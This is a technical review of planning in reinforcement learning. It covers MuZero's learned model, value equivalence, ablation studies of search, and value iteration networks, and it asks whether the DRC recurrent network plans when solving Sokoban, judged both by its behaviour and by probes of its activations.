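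*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) uses this loop in an experiment on AlphaZero that changes only the prior at the root of the search during training. The reward, network architecture and loss function stay the same, so the change can reach the network only through the visit counts it learns to imitate and the positions that come up in its games.

AlphaZero plans in both senses, because it looks ahead before each move and uses a model to improve a stored policy. It is harder to say which of the two makes it strong, because comparing an agent that always searches with one that never does changes both at once.

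### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute what follows each move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns a substitute for them. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi and set a new state of the art on Atari games, where it had no access to the rules. Its model consists of three learned functions:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network.
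- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy prior and a value estimate.

The search runs entirely on hidden states. As *OptionZero* (2025) sets out, each simulation has three phases: selection, expansion and backup. The value estimate takes the place of a rollout. If the search reaches a new state after $\ell$ moves, it backs up the predicted rewards plus the discounted value estimate:

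$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{\ell-1} r^\ell + \gamma^\ell v^\ell$$

In the corridor, a search that goes right three times from cell 1 would add three predicted rewards of 0 to the value estimate of 1 for cell 4, discounted to 0.729.

To train the model, MuZero takes a segment of real experience and encodes its first state. It then applies the dynamics function to the actions that the agent actually took, typically for five steps. At each step $k$, it compares three predictions with three targets:

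$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Bigl[\,\ell^r(r^k, r^{\text{env}}_{t+k}) + \ell^v(v^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell^p(\pi^k, \pi^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+k})\Bigr]$$

The reward target $r^{\text{env}}$ is the real reward, and the value target $z$ combines several real rewards with a later search's value estimate. The policy target $\pi^{\text{MCTS}}$ is the proportion of the search's visits that went to each action. The loss does not compare predicted hidden states with the states that actually followed.

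### Value equivalence

The idea that justifies such a model is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver introduced in 2020. They argued that the design of a model should depend on its use. A planner uses a model to compute backups, so a model is good enough if its backups are correct. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the one-step backup is

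$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,\bigr]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if a Bellman backup gives the same result under the model as under the environment for every policy and function in those sets. The definition extends to backups over $k$ steps. As $k$ goes to infinity, the result no longer depends on the functions, and the model only has to give the correct value for every policy in the set.

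Suppose each cell of the corridor has a lamp that changes colour at random. A model trained to predict the next observation must spend some of its capacity on the lamps, while a value-equivalent model can ignore them. But value equivalence is defined relative to a set of policies. If the set contains only the policy "always go right", a model that wrongly predicts a reward of 5 for going left from cell 3 is still value equivalent, because that policy never goes left. A search that used this model would go left from cell 3 because of the error. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, the model has to be value equivalent for all deterministic policies.

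Sutton and Barto's definition of a model requires it to predict the next state as well as the reward, and it isn't obvious that MuZero's network contains one. The next state it predicts is a learned hidden state, and nobody can read the position of a ball or a stone from it without further training. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested whether this matters in Go and the Atari game Breakout by adding two terms to the loss. One trained the hidden states to reconstruct the observations, and the other trained the predicted hidden states to match those computed from real observations. Varying the weights of these terms produced no clear trend in playing strength, so MuZero seems to get little benefit from a model that can reproduce the observations. I would count its dynamics function as a model because the agent uses it to predict and compare the results of actions, which is what the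 definition is meant to capture.

### How accurate the learned model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied how good that model is in three small environments. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually brought.

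The models were nearly perfect over short horizons, but their errors grew steadily with the number of steps, even for the policy that had produced the training data. He and colleagues then ranked all possible action sequences of four or eight steps by how likely the agent was to take them, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. Models saved early in training also gave inaccurate estimates for the policy that the same agent adopted later, with large errors in the cart and spacecraft tasks. Such errors can hinder planning, because a search can discover a better policy only if the model's estimates rank it higher.

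To see how much the model alone could contribute, He and colleagues replaced the value network in the search with rollouts inside the model. They also ran searches without the policy prior, so that the program considered all actions equally. Search without the prior worked with a perfect simulator. With the learned model, it worked to some degree in the cart task and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the prior, search with the learned model improved on the policy network in the cart and spacecraft tasks, though far less than search with the true dynamics did, and it brought no improvement in Breakout.

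Besides saving time, the prior seems to keep the search close to actions that the agent has often taken, where the model is accurate. He et al. speculate that the learned model may help MuZero mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent policies and values.

The experiment doesn't show this, though if it did, MuZero's search would look less like foresight. The full MuZero agents, with both value network and prior, performed substantially better than their policy networks alone throughout training in all three environments. He et al. also note that their findings may not apply to agents with additional losses.

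### What the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the effects of search in training from its effect on play. MuZero uses search to compute targets for the network, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions when the trained agent is tested. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, two Atari games and three simulated robots. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero agent.

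| Variant | Search for training targets | Search for acting in training | Search when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One move deep | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One move deep | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training adds 43.6 points to the One-Step agent, and search at test time adds another 9.7, so about four fifths of the gain comes from training. The two uses of search during training contribute roughly equally, and their separate gains add up almost exactly to the combined gain. The One-Step agent still has a model that looks one move ahead, so the table doesn't show how much MuZero's score would drop without any model.

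The medians don't show the large differences between tasks. Search at test time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a double pendulum. It made little difference in most other tasks, including Sokoban, which people usually regard as a planning puzzle. Allowing up to 625 simulations per move improved play slightly in Sokoban and Acrobot, but the median score across tasks was 4.7 points below the baseline.

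The trees didn't have to be deep either. Hamrick and colleagues limited them to one, two, three or five moves, and in most tasks the limit hardly mattered. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents trained with two-move trees performed reasonably well, though deeper trees helped. Using the selection rule to explore below the root mattered only in Go. The number of simulations had a stronger effect, but in many tasks too many hurt performance, and in Ms. Pacman two per move were enough to learn well. Danihelka and others later obtained strong play in Go with only two or four simulations per move, as He and colleagues note.

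An inaccurate model is only one reason more search can hurt. Hamrick et al. replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy prior, and performance collapsed even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, five steps of this search examine each of the five possible actions once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest estimated value. This agent did much worse than one that followed its policy network without searching. The value network had presumably learned little about positions that follow bad moves, since the agent rarely made such moves, and it sometimes rated those positions too highly. He et al. found the same kind of weakness in the learned dynamics.

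On the narrow definition, the Learn+Data agent doesn't plan when tested, although it keeps nine tenths of the full agent's score. Some chess networks also play well without search. Looking ahead may therefore be mostly a way of training a good policy, but only when the stored policy has become good. More recent experiments cover cases where it hasn't.

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, taught real robots to handle objects from scratch in under 40 minutes. The robots saw demonstrations but received no reward signal, so the system had to infer the reward. Before each action, the agent sampled many short plans, predicted their outcomes with a learned model, and chose what to do by giving more weight to plans with higher predicted returns. The best version of the agent succeeded in 82% of trials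 on a pick-and-place task, against 16% for the same system without the planner. The figures were 55% and 4% for placing a mug on a plate, and 100% and 64% for pushing a block.

These gaps are far larger than those in MuZero, probably because a policy that has trained for 40 minutes on a changing estimate of the reward leaves much more room for improvement. However, Han and colleagues removed the planner from both training and testing, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better actions from the benefit of collecting better data. They also averaged over only three training runs per task.

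*Look Before You Leap* (2026) used Monte Carlo tree search only to produce training data. A fixed network that turns images and instructions into robot actions proposes several candidate actions, and a second network trained on the search results chooses among them. On a set of navigation tasks, the full method succeeded 56.11% of the time. Success fell to 50.83% when the second network was trained on ordinary rollouts instead of tree search, and to 39.17% when there was only one candidate action. Most of the improvement thus came from comparing several actions before taking one, and tree search made the comparison more reliable. On another set of tasks, success rose from 45.42% with a quarter of the search data to 57.22% with all of it.

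### Decision-time against background planning

Hamrick and colleagues varied the search within one agent. Alver and Precup compared agents that plan when choosing each action with agents that plan in the background. They made the comparison first in theory and then in small grid worlds.

Their first result concerns simple agents that store their models and values in tables. The decision-time agent runs rollouts with a fixed policy and picks the best first action, like the coin-tossing program in the corridor. The background agent is a version of Dyna-Q that keeps planning until its values stop changing. The background agent does at least as well as the decision-time agent if the model ranks their two policies in the same order as the real environment does, and the decision-time agent does at least as well if the model reverses that order.

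In the corridor with a correct model, the rollout agent in cell 1 goes left and gets 0.5, while the background agent goes right, for a discounted return of 0.729. Suppose instead that the reward at the right end is actually 0, but both models still predict 1. The background agent follows its model's prediction to the right end and gets nothing, while the rollout agent still goes left and gets 0.5. Less thorough planning did better here because it exploited the model's error less. Alver and Precup found this pattern in a grid world with ten hand-made models ranging from very bad to perfect. When the agents started with bad models and corrected them through experience, the decision-time agent led at first, but the background agent later overtook it.

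The theory compares a weak form of decision-time planning with a thorough form of background planning. Alver and Precup excluded exhaustive search because it is too slow for tasks that need fast responses. Their second comparison, between neural-network agents, is more relevant to systems like MuZero. The decision-time agent searched with its learned model and updated its values only from real experience. The background agent also updated its values from simulated experience, which slowed its learning or kept it from performing well in grids that were hard to model. The decision-time agent performed only slightly worse when its search used the model for 15 steps instead of one.

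The decision-time agent also did significantly better on test levels it had never trained on, because it could improve on its stored policy when it met them. Hamrick and colleagues, however, found that search with the learned model gave only very slight gains in new mazes of a simplified Pac-Man. Search with the true simulator helped more, but the agent still did much worse than one trained on those mazes. The two results are compatible, because Alver and Precup compared their decision-time agent with a background planner that was held back by its own simulated data. Zhao reports that decision-time planning generalises better when the agent can restrict its reasoning to the parts of the state that matter for the current decision. Searching for longer doesn't seem to give the same benefit.

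### A definition based on access and storage

Moerland and colleagues define planning differently. They found existing definitions too vague to separate it from reinforcement learning and proposed two tests.

The first test concerns how an algorithm can access the environment's dynamics. An agent acting in the real world has irreversible access, because after each action it must continue from wherever it ends up. A program with a model has reversible access and can query the result of any action in any state, in any order. Moerland and colleagues define a model by this reversible access. They distinguish two types of reversible model: distribution models, which value iteration uses, and sample models, which MCTS uses.

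The second test is whether the solution is local or global. A local solution stores estimates for only some states and is temporary, like the tree that MCTS builds before a move. A global solution covers all states and is permanent, like a table of action values or a trained policy network.

Planning, on their definition, uses a model and stores only a local solution. Any algorithm that stores a global solution is reinforcement learning, and it is model-based if it also uses a model. The three definitions sort the main algorithms as follows:

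| Algorithm | Computing a policy from a model | Looking ahead before each action | Moerland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Not planning | Not planning | Model-free reinforcement learning |
| Value iteration | Planning | Not planning | Model-based reinforcement learning |
| Dyna | Planning | Not planning | Model-based reinforcement learning |
| MCTS without a learned network | Planning | Planning | Planning |
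| AlphaZero | Planning | Planning | Model-based reinforcement learning |

Moerland and colleagues treat value iteration and AlphaZero as borderline cases because both combine a model with a global solution, and they classify them by the global solution. They trace model-based reinforcement learning back to Dyna, which learns a model from irreversible experience and then queries that model freely to improve a permanent value function.

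Under this definition, AlphaZero is not classed as a planner, although it examines many continuations before every move. The label applies to the whole algorithm, and AlphaZero combines planning with learning, which makes it model-based reinforcement learning. The definition is useful for sorting algorithms into two research traditions, but less useful for deciding what an agent is doing at a given moment, since AlphaZero's search before a move is the same computation whether or not the program later trains on the result.

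These definitions treat the DRC network that plays Sokoban differently. Its weights are a permanent solution for all levels, so Moerland and colleagues' scheme classes its training as reinforcement learning whatever happens inside the network. Sutton and Barto's definition and the narrower view both leave open whether DRC plans, but the narrower view has a stricter condition. DRC would have to predict the consequences of several possible moves in the current level and choose by comparing them.

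## Planning judged by behaviour: networks built to plan and generic networks that act as if they do

AlphaZero and MuZero run a search that their designers wrote, guided by estimates from their networks. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups built the planning algorithm into their networks so that training would adjust it too. Guez and colleagues then introduced DRC, a network without this built-in planning structure, which solved more Sokoban levels than the networks that had it. They argued that we should judge whether an agent plans by how it behaves.

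### Value iteration inside a network

An ordinary network can learn to navigate the mazes it trains on and still do badly in new ones. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, attribute this to such networks having no planning computation. They added one by using a similarity between value iteration and the convolutional layer, the standard building block of image-processing networks. A convolutional layer moves small filters across an image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring points at every position, producing its own output map, called a channel. Value iteration on a grid does nearly the same thing, because the value of moving in some direction is a weighted sum of the rewards and values of nearby squares.

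Their value iteration network (VIN) chooses a move in these steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the picture of the maze into a reward map, with a number for every square.
2. A convolutional layer with one channel per action computes action values for every square from the reward map and the current value map, which starts at zero.
3. The network takes the largest action value at each square, and these become the new value map.
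4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same filters, $K$ times in all.
5. An attention step picks out the action values for the square where the agent stands.
6. A small ordinary network turns those values into a probability for each move.

*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) writes steps 2 and 3 compactly as

$$Q^{(k)}_{a,s} = \sum_{\delta}\Bigl(P^R_{a,\delta}\,\hat R_{s+\delta} + P^V_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}_{s+\delta}\Bigr), \qquad V^{(k)}_s = \max_a Q^{(k)}_{a,s}$$

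where $\hat R$ is the reward map, $P^R$ and $P^V$ are the learned filters, and $\delta$ runs over a square and its neighbours.

In the corridor, the channel for going right needs a weight of 1 on the reward of the square to the right and 0.9 on its value, and the channel for going left needs the same weights on the square to the left. But the filters are the same at every square, so the network can't represent the episode stopping at either end. It plans for an agent that collects the 1 at the right end, steps back and collects it again. With enough repetitions of the calculation, its action values in cell 1 settle at 3.84 for going right and 3.61 for going left. These are far from the correct 0.729 and 0.5, but the agent still goes right. Tamar and colleagues allowed for this by assuming only that some simplified problem exists whose solution helps with the real one, and they left the network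 to find it.

Training adjusts the filters and the reward layers together by passing errors in the final choice of move back through all $K$ repetitions. It never compares the filters with the true transitions. In a grid with random obstacles, the trained network gave obstacles a large negative reward, the goal a large positive one and other squares a small negative one. The resulting values rose towards the goal along paths around the obstacles.

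In most of the experiments, the networks learned by imitating optimal moves. On new 8 × 8 maps, VIN reached the goal 99.6% of the time and an ordinary convolutional network 97.9%. On 28 × 28 maps, the figures were 97% and 74.2%. Another network without a planning module predicted single moves slightly better than VIN on the large maps, yet reached the goal only 76.6% of the time, presumably because it made its mistakes where a wrong move kept it from the goal. When trained by reinforcement learning on 16 × 16 maps, VIN succeeded on 82.5% of new maps and the ordinary network on 33.1%.

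Repeating the same filters also helped. When Tamar and colleagues gave each of the $K$ repetitions its own weights and trained on a fifth of the data, success fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. However, according to *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022), longer planning horizons need more repetitions to carry value from the goal to distant squares. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* reports that VIN never quite learns to rule out forbidden moves and often gets stuck in place.

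VIN plans under both definitions discussed so far. It contains a model, however distorted, and before each move it uses that model to compute the consequences of possible moves. Its designers built in this structure, and training only set the parameters.

### Learning to use rollouts and search trees

In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) introduced I2A, an agent that learns how to use rollouts from an explicit model. They trained the model beforehand, on the experience of a partly trained agent, to predict the next image and reward. Before each move, I2A runs one rollout for every possible action, usually five steps long. A recurrent network condenses each rollout into a list of numbers, and the policy network combines these lists with the output of an ordinary model-free network. I2A therefore learns how to interpret the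 model's predictions, and can learn to ignore them. It still played about as well with a poor model, whose predicted images had missing and duplicated boxes, whereas an agent that simply added up predicted rewards and values did far worse.

On Sokoban, I2A solved 85% of levels with five-step rollouts and more than 90% with 15-step rollouts. A standard model-free network stayed below 60%, and a larger one reached 70%. I2A is only partly model-free, because it learns its policy by model-free reinforcement learning but uses an explicit model to act.

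*TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017) describes two networks that contain a small search tree, which TreeQN uses to compute action values and ATreeC uses to compute a policy. Training can adjust every part of the tree, and both networks did better than versions without the tree on a box-pushing task and several Atari games. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) applies the idea to Monte Carlo tree search, replacing the usual counts and averages in the tree with learned vectors. MCTSnets learned Sokoban by imitating an expert, and Guez and colleagues report that it solved 84% of levels.

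### Judging an agent by what it does

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues proposed that a network might learn to plan without any of this structure if it had enough capacity and could compute in repeated steps. To test this, they needed a way to tell whether a network was planning. Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, which in their view describes the mechanism and neglects its effect, foresight.

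They supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose that a deep network learns from examples in a difficult domain to copy a planner almost perfectly. They ask: "Should a definition of planning rule out the resulting agent as effectively planning?" They answered by taking what they call a behaviourist approach, which measures planning by how the agent acts in its environment. They looked for three properties:

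- Generalisation: the agent should cope with new situations in a space too large to memorise. A simple network will struggle to predict the value of every chess position, but a planner can work out the position in front of it.
- Data efficiency: the agent should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position.
- Use of thinking time: the agent should perform better if it has longer to compute, especially where mistakes are irreversible.

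Guez and colleagues argue that an agent equipped with planning should have these three properties. This is weaker than a definition, since an agent could have all three for some other reason.

### The DRC network

DRC begins with a convolutional encoder, which turns the picture of a Sokoban level into a 10 × 10 grid with 32 numbers for each square. Its core is a stack of ConvLSTM modules. An LSTM is a standard recurrent unit that carries a memory from one step to the next. It has learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the memory it keeps, how much new content it writes and how much it passes on. A ConvLSTM keeps a separate small memory for every square of the grid and updates it from the neighbouring squares. For each module, the update is

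$$c' = g_f \odot c + g_i \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h' = g_o \odot \tanh(c')$$

where $c$ is the old memory, $c'$ the new one, $h'$ the module's output, $u$ the proposed new content and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. The network computes $u$ and the gates $g_f$, $g_i$ and $g_o$ with 3 × 3 filters from the encoded picture, the module's own last output and the output of the module below.

DRC($D$, $N$) stacks $D$ modules and runs the stack $N$ times on every observation, with the same weights each time. If $f_\theta$ is one pass through the stack, $e_t$ the encoded picture and $s_t$ the contents of all the modules, then DRC(3,3) computes

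$$s_t = f_\theta\bigl(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t\bigr)$$

The network carries $s_t$ into the next time step, so it can continue a computation after the player has moved. A 3 × 3 filter reaches one square in each direction, so nine module updates can move information roughly nine squares, almost the width of a level. One shortcut feeds the top module's output back to the bottom module in the next pass, and another gives every square a summary of the whole grid. Without the summary, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score. A small network at the end turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the state's value.

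Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA. Two hundred copies of the agent played levels while a central program updated the weights. For an action $a_t$ taken after the history of observations $h_t$, the policy's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\bigl(g_t - v_\theta(h_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $g_t$ is an estimate of the return and $v_\theta(h_t)$ is the value the network had expected. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. Errors pass back through at most 20 time steps. No part of the training asks the network to predict the next observation, and no part of the design represents a rollout, a search tree or a map of values. The only obvious help is that the memory has the same layout as the board.

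### Solving unfamiliar levels

The table shows the share of unfamiliar Sokoban levels each network solved in tests by Guez and colleagues, and each network's number of adjustable weights. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network without memory, a CNN is a simpler one, and the plain LSTM stores its memory as a single list of numbers that isn't arranged like the board.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Weights | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
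|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | None | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, 15-step rollouts | Rollouts | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| Plain LSTM(3,3) | None | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

The comparison is less damaging to the specialised networks than it looks. I2A had solved 90% of levels in its own paper. Guez and colleagues explain that the original agent trained on freshly generated levels with a model learned in advance, while their version trained on a fixed set of levels and learned the model at the same time as the policy. They tried 102 settings for VIN, but it is a poor match for Sokoban because it stores values for each square, while a Sokoban state includes the positions of the player and all four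 boxes. In an open area of 8 × 8 squares, the player and boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways.

VIN did much better at finding a path through a 32 × 32 grid of obstacles, the kind of task it was designed for. After a million steps, it solved 80% of grids, against 30% for DRC and 3% for a CNN. Its built-in structure gave it this faster start, but after ten million steps DRC had overtaken it, solving 99% of grids against VIN's 97%.

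Guez and colleagues also took agents trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven, on a board of the same size. The performance of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5 percentage points and that of the smaller DRC(1,1) by 18.5. Weber and colleagues had reported a 34-point fall for I2A, from 87% to 53%. Of these agents, only I2A simulates the consequences of its moves, so maintaining performance with extra boxes is not a reliable sign of looking ahead.

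The ResNet raises a similar problem. It has no memory between moves and no planning structure, yet it scored within three points of DRC. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that a deep feedforward network could in principle carry out an iterative procedure across its layers, so perhaps the ResNet plans too. But then we can't use a high score to tell which networks plan unless we already know what a network without planning would score.

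Good heuristics are the obvious alternative explanation. "Never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" applies to every level, and a network could learn many subtler rules of this kind. Most of the ordinary levels also seem to need little foresight. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which has a single module and makes a single pass, and wiped its memory at every step. It still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels, which they call "unfiltered". To build a "medium" set, they kept newly generated levels that this network failed ten times in a row. The "hard" set consists of medium levels that a DRC(3,3) trained on the unfiltered and medium sets also failed ten times.

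The harder sets therefore make better tests. A DRC(9,1), with nine modules and one pass, solved 94% of medium levels after a billion steps of training on that set, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). On the hard set, it solved 80% of levels in less than 48 minutes. Levin tree search, which uses a policy to decide which positions to examine first, solved 94% but took 10 hours. Its policy was a DRC(1,1), so the comparison was between a larger network and a smaller one with search added.

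DRC can also fail on larger boards. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows a winding 16 × 16 level that the original DRC(3,3) fails to solve. Whatever procedure DRC uses therefore does not automatically extend to every board size. DRC may still have a planning procedure, since planning programs also fail when they run out of time.

The scores from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained a range of ConvLSTM networks for only 50 million steps and tested them on 1,000 unfiltered levels. They compared networks that carry their state from move to move with networks that start afresh at every move, at roughly equal computation per move. The best recurrent network solved 98.7%, and the best one without memory solved 93.0%. They cite 94.5% for Thinker, an agent that learns to plan with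 a learned model, and 91.3% for a reproduction of DRC(3,3), both after the same amount of training. After two billion steps, DRC(3,3) reached 99.3% and a ResNet 97.9%. Networks now fail so few ordinary levels that scores on them no longer help much in telling which designs plan.

The comparison at equal computation is more informative. The best recurrent network had four layers, while the best network without memory had 16. With one layer, the recurrent network solved 96.2% of levels and the memoryless one 4.6%. Sokoban seems to need a long chain of computation, which a network can carry out either in many layers at once or in a few layers over many moves. The memoryless DRC(1,1) that solved about 95% of levels doesn't fit this explanation well. It had different output layers and probably trained for much longer, so the amount of computation needed may depend heavily on such details. Anokhin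 and colleagues show that sequential computation helps, but that computation need not be a search.

### Learning from few levels

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained the networks repeatedly on a limited set of 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the larger network, DRC(3,3), did 6.5 percentage points worse on unfamiliar levels than on those it had trained on. This generalisation gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also did better on unfamiliar levels for every size of training set. Results were similar in Boxworld, a game about collecting keys in the right order.

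DRC(3,3) has only about 300,000 more weights than DRC(1,1) but does around three times as much computation per move, so the extra computation may explain the smaller gap. VIN's results support this explanation, since it needed less data when its repetitions shared their weights. However, Guez and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained both DRC networks to imitate an expert's moves. The two had similar errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on new levels. The advantage thus seems to come from the network's architecture, and it appears even when the task is to copy single moves.

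The experiment also lacked the most relevant comparisons, because it tested one DRC against another but included no ResNet and no agent with an explicit model. Moreover, an agent trained on few levels can still have a lot of experience. Guez and colleagues motivate the criterion by arguing that an agent can learn the rules of a game quickly and then plan with them. The rules of Sokoban are the same in every level, so an agent that learned them and searched would need very few levels. Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels than networks trained on larger sets did on theirs. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a large set contains easy levels from which an agent can progress to harder ones.

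Data efficiency is the weakest of the three criteria because fast learning can have causes other than planning, as the comparison with Dyna showed. DRC was far ahead of the other networks after 20 million steps, but its lead could come from having a memory laid out like the board.

### Extra time to think

For the thinking-time test, Guez and colleagues gave networks already trained on unfiltered levels up to ten thinking steps before their first move. They tested five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. The extra steps raised the DRC networks' performance by about 5%, although the networks saw nothing new and their weights stayed the same. A plain LSTM did not improve. Guez and colleagues conclude that DRC has learned a strategy that it refines through a series of identical steps, as a planning algorithm does.

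This result is harder to explain by stored responses than the others. A table that maps each picture to a move would give the same move however long it waited. But extra steps could help without any search. DRC's memory is blank at the start of a level, and its filters spread information mainly from square to square. It may need a few steps to combine what it sees in different parts of the board, for example to notice that a wall on one side blocks a route to a target on the other. Having that information would improve its moves whether it used a heuristic or a plan.

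The plain LSTM is also a weak control. Even the larger version solved only 74% of unfiltered levels, so it had learned little that it could refine. A better control would be a network as strong as DRC that was known to rely on heuristics, but nobody has one.

Not all planners benefit from extra time, as Hamrick and colleagues found with MuZero, so an agent can plan without passing the test. DRC may also gain less from enforced waiting than it otherwise would, because it sometimes paces before its first push, which already gives it extra time.

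Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, built an agent that varies how much it computes before each move. It repeatedly applies one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to the same observation. It stops when its probabilities for the possible moves barely change between loops or, in training, after 16 loops. It carries no memory between moves. On Sokoban, it had about twice the success rate of a network with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many weights. Versions restricted to four or eight loops did substantially worse, while one that always ran 16 did as well as the agent that could stop early but took much longer.

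In levels it solved, the agent also used more loops when more pushes remained, averaging about six with one push left and more than ten with 19 left. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes. A network that works out solutions would be expected to show this pattern, because longer solutions take longer to work out. But the stopping rule would produce a similar pattern in any network that revises its choice until it settles, if positions far from the solution are harder to judge. Rusch and colleagues also looked inside the network to see what changes from loop to loop, which behaviour alone can't reveal.

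Value iteration is a planning algorithm that works by spreading information, so the fact that such networks spread information across the board doesn't rule out that they plan. Whether they do depends on what information they spread. DRC is doing something close to value iteration if its extra steps pass along the consequences of possible pushes, but not if they only help it recognise a familiar kind of position.

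### The behaviourist's reply

A behaviourist can accept most of these objections and still ask why they matter. Value iteration, Monte Carlo tree search and the computations inside VIN work very differently, but we call them all planning because they lead to actions that take later consequences into account. If a new network produces such actions by an unfamiliar method, refusing to call it planning looks like a prejudice in favour of methods we already understand.

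The usual counterexample to judging planning by behaviour is a lookup table like the one for the corridor. The behaviourist can reply that no table of practical size could cover every Sokoban level, so a network with two million weights that solves levels it has never seen must be working something out from the level it is given. Calling the result "heuristics" doesn't settle much, since heuristics that solved every level, however long the solution, would do everything we want from a planner. If they work only on easy levels, testing the network on harder ones will show this.

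This reply is strong against the table but weaker against partial heuristics, because all actual tests are finite. Two agents can choose the same moves on every level in a test set but choose differently on a larger board or when the rewards change. The perfect emulator in the thought experiment would be hard to exclude because it matches a planner in every possible situation. Tests of a network trained on examples show only that it matches in situations like those examples. DRC does not match a thorough search even on its own hard levels.

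Guez and colleagues also make claims about what happens inside the network, which a strict behaviourist would not. They write that their results suggest the networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning, and that the network appears to compute its plan over many steps. The gain from thinking steps gives these claims some support, since it shows that the network continues to do useful work on a position that hasn't changed. Finding out whether that work consists of forming a plan requires looking at the network's activations, as Bush and colleagues later did.

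## Planning as an internal plan that causes the action: what was found inside the Sokoban network

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, have studied whether the activations of DRC networks contain plans and whether those plans determine the networks' moves. Both groups began by defining a plan inside a network, because the answer depends on the definition.

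### Two definitions of an internal plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence how it acts.

This is decision-time planning without requiring an explicit model. The agent must predict the results of its actions, but it can use any method to do so.

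Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan simply as the sequence of the agent's future actions, and then say when a network represents it. Let $z_t$ be the network's activations now, $s_k$ a state that may come up later and $a_k$ the action the agent would take there. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, meets two requirements:

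- Prediction: $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average, so the later actions can be read from the present activations.
- Causality: changing $z_t$ changes the later actions in the way that $m$ predicts.

Search goes further by generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value.

An agent can represent a plan causally without searching. Suppose the agent in the corridor stored its four arrows in memory. We could read its route from them, and reversing an arrow would reverse the agent's direction, but the agent would never have considered another route. It would fail Bush and colleagues' second condition because it never evaluated a plan. Most of the later disagreement about DRC concerns this condition.

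### Reading routes from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on unfiltered levels. They then considered what the network would have to represent if it planned. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so they expected a plan made of facts about single squares and looked for two of them:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.
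- Box push direction: the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each of the two facts about a square has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The researchers found the correct values for every square by letting the agent finish the level and then checking what it had done. Both facts are about the agent's future behaviour, which isn't visible on the board.

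The network keeps 32 numbers per square in the memory of each of its three modules. A linear probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ for one square and gives each possible answer $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

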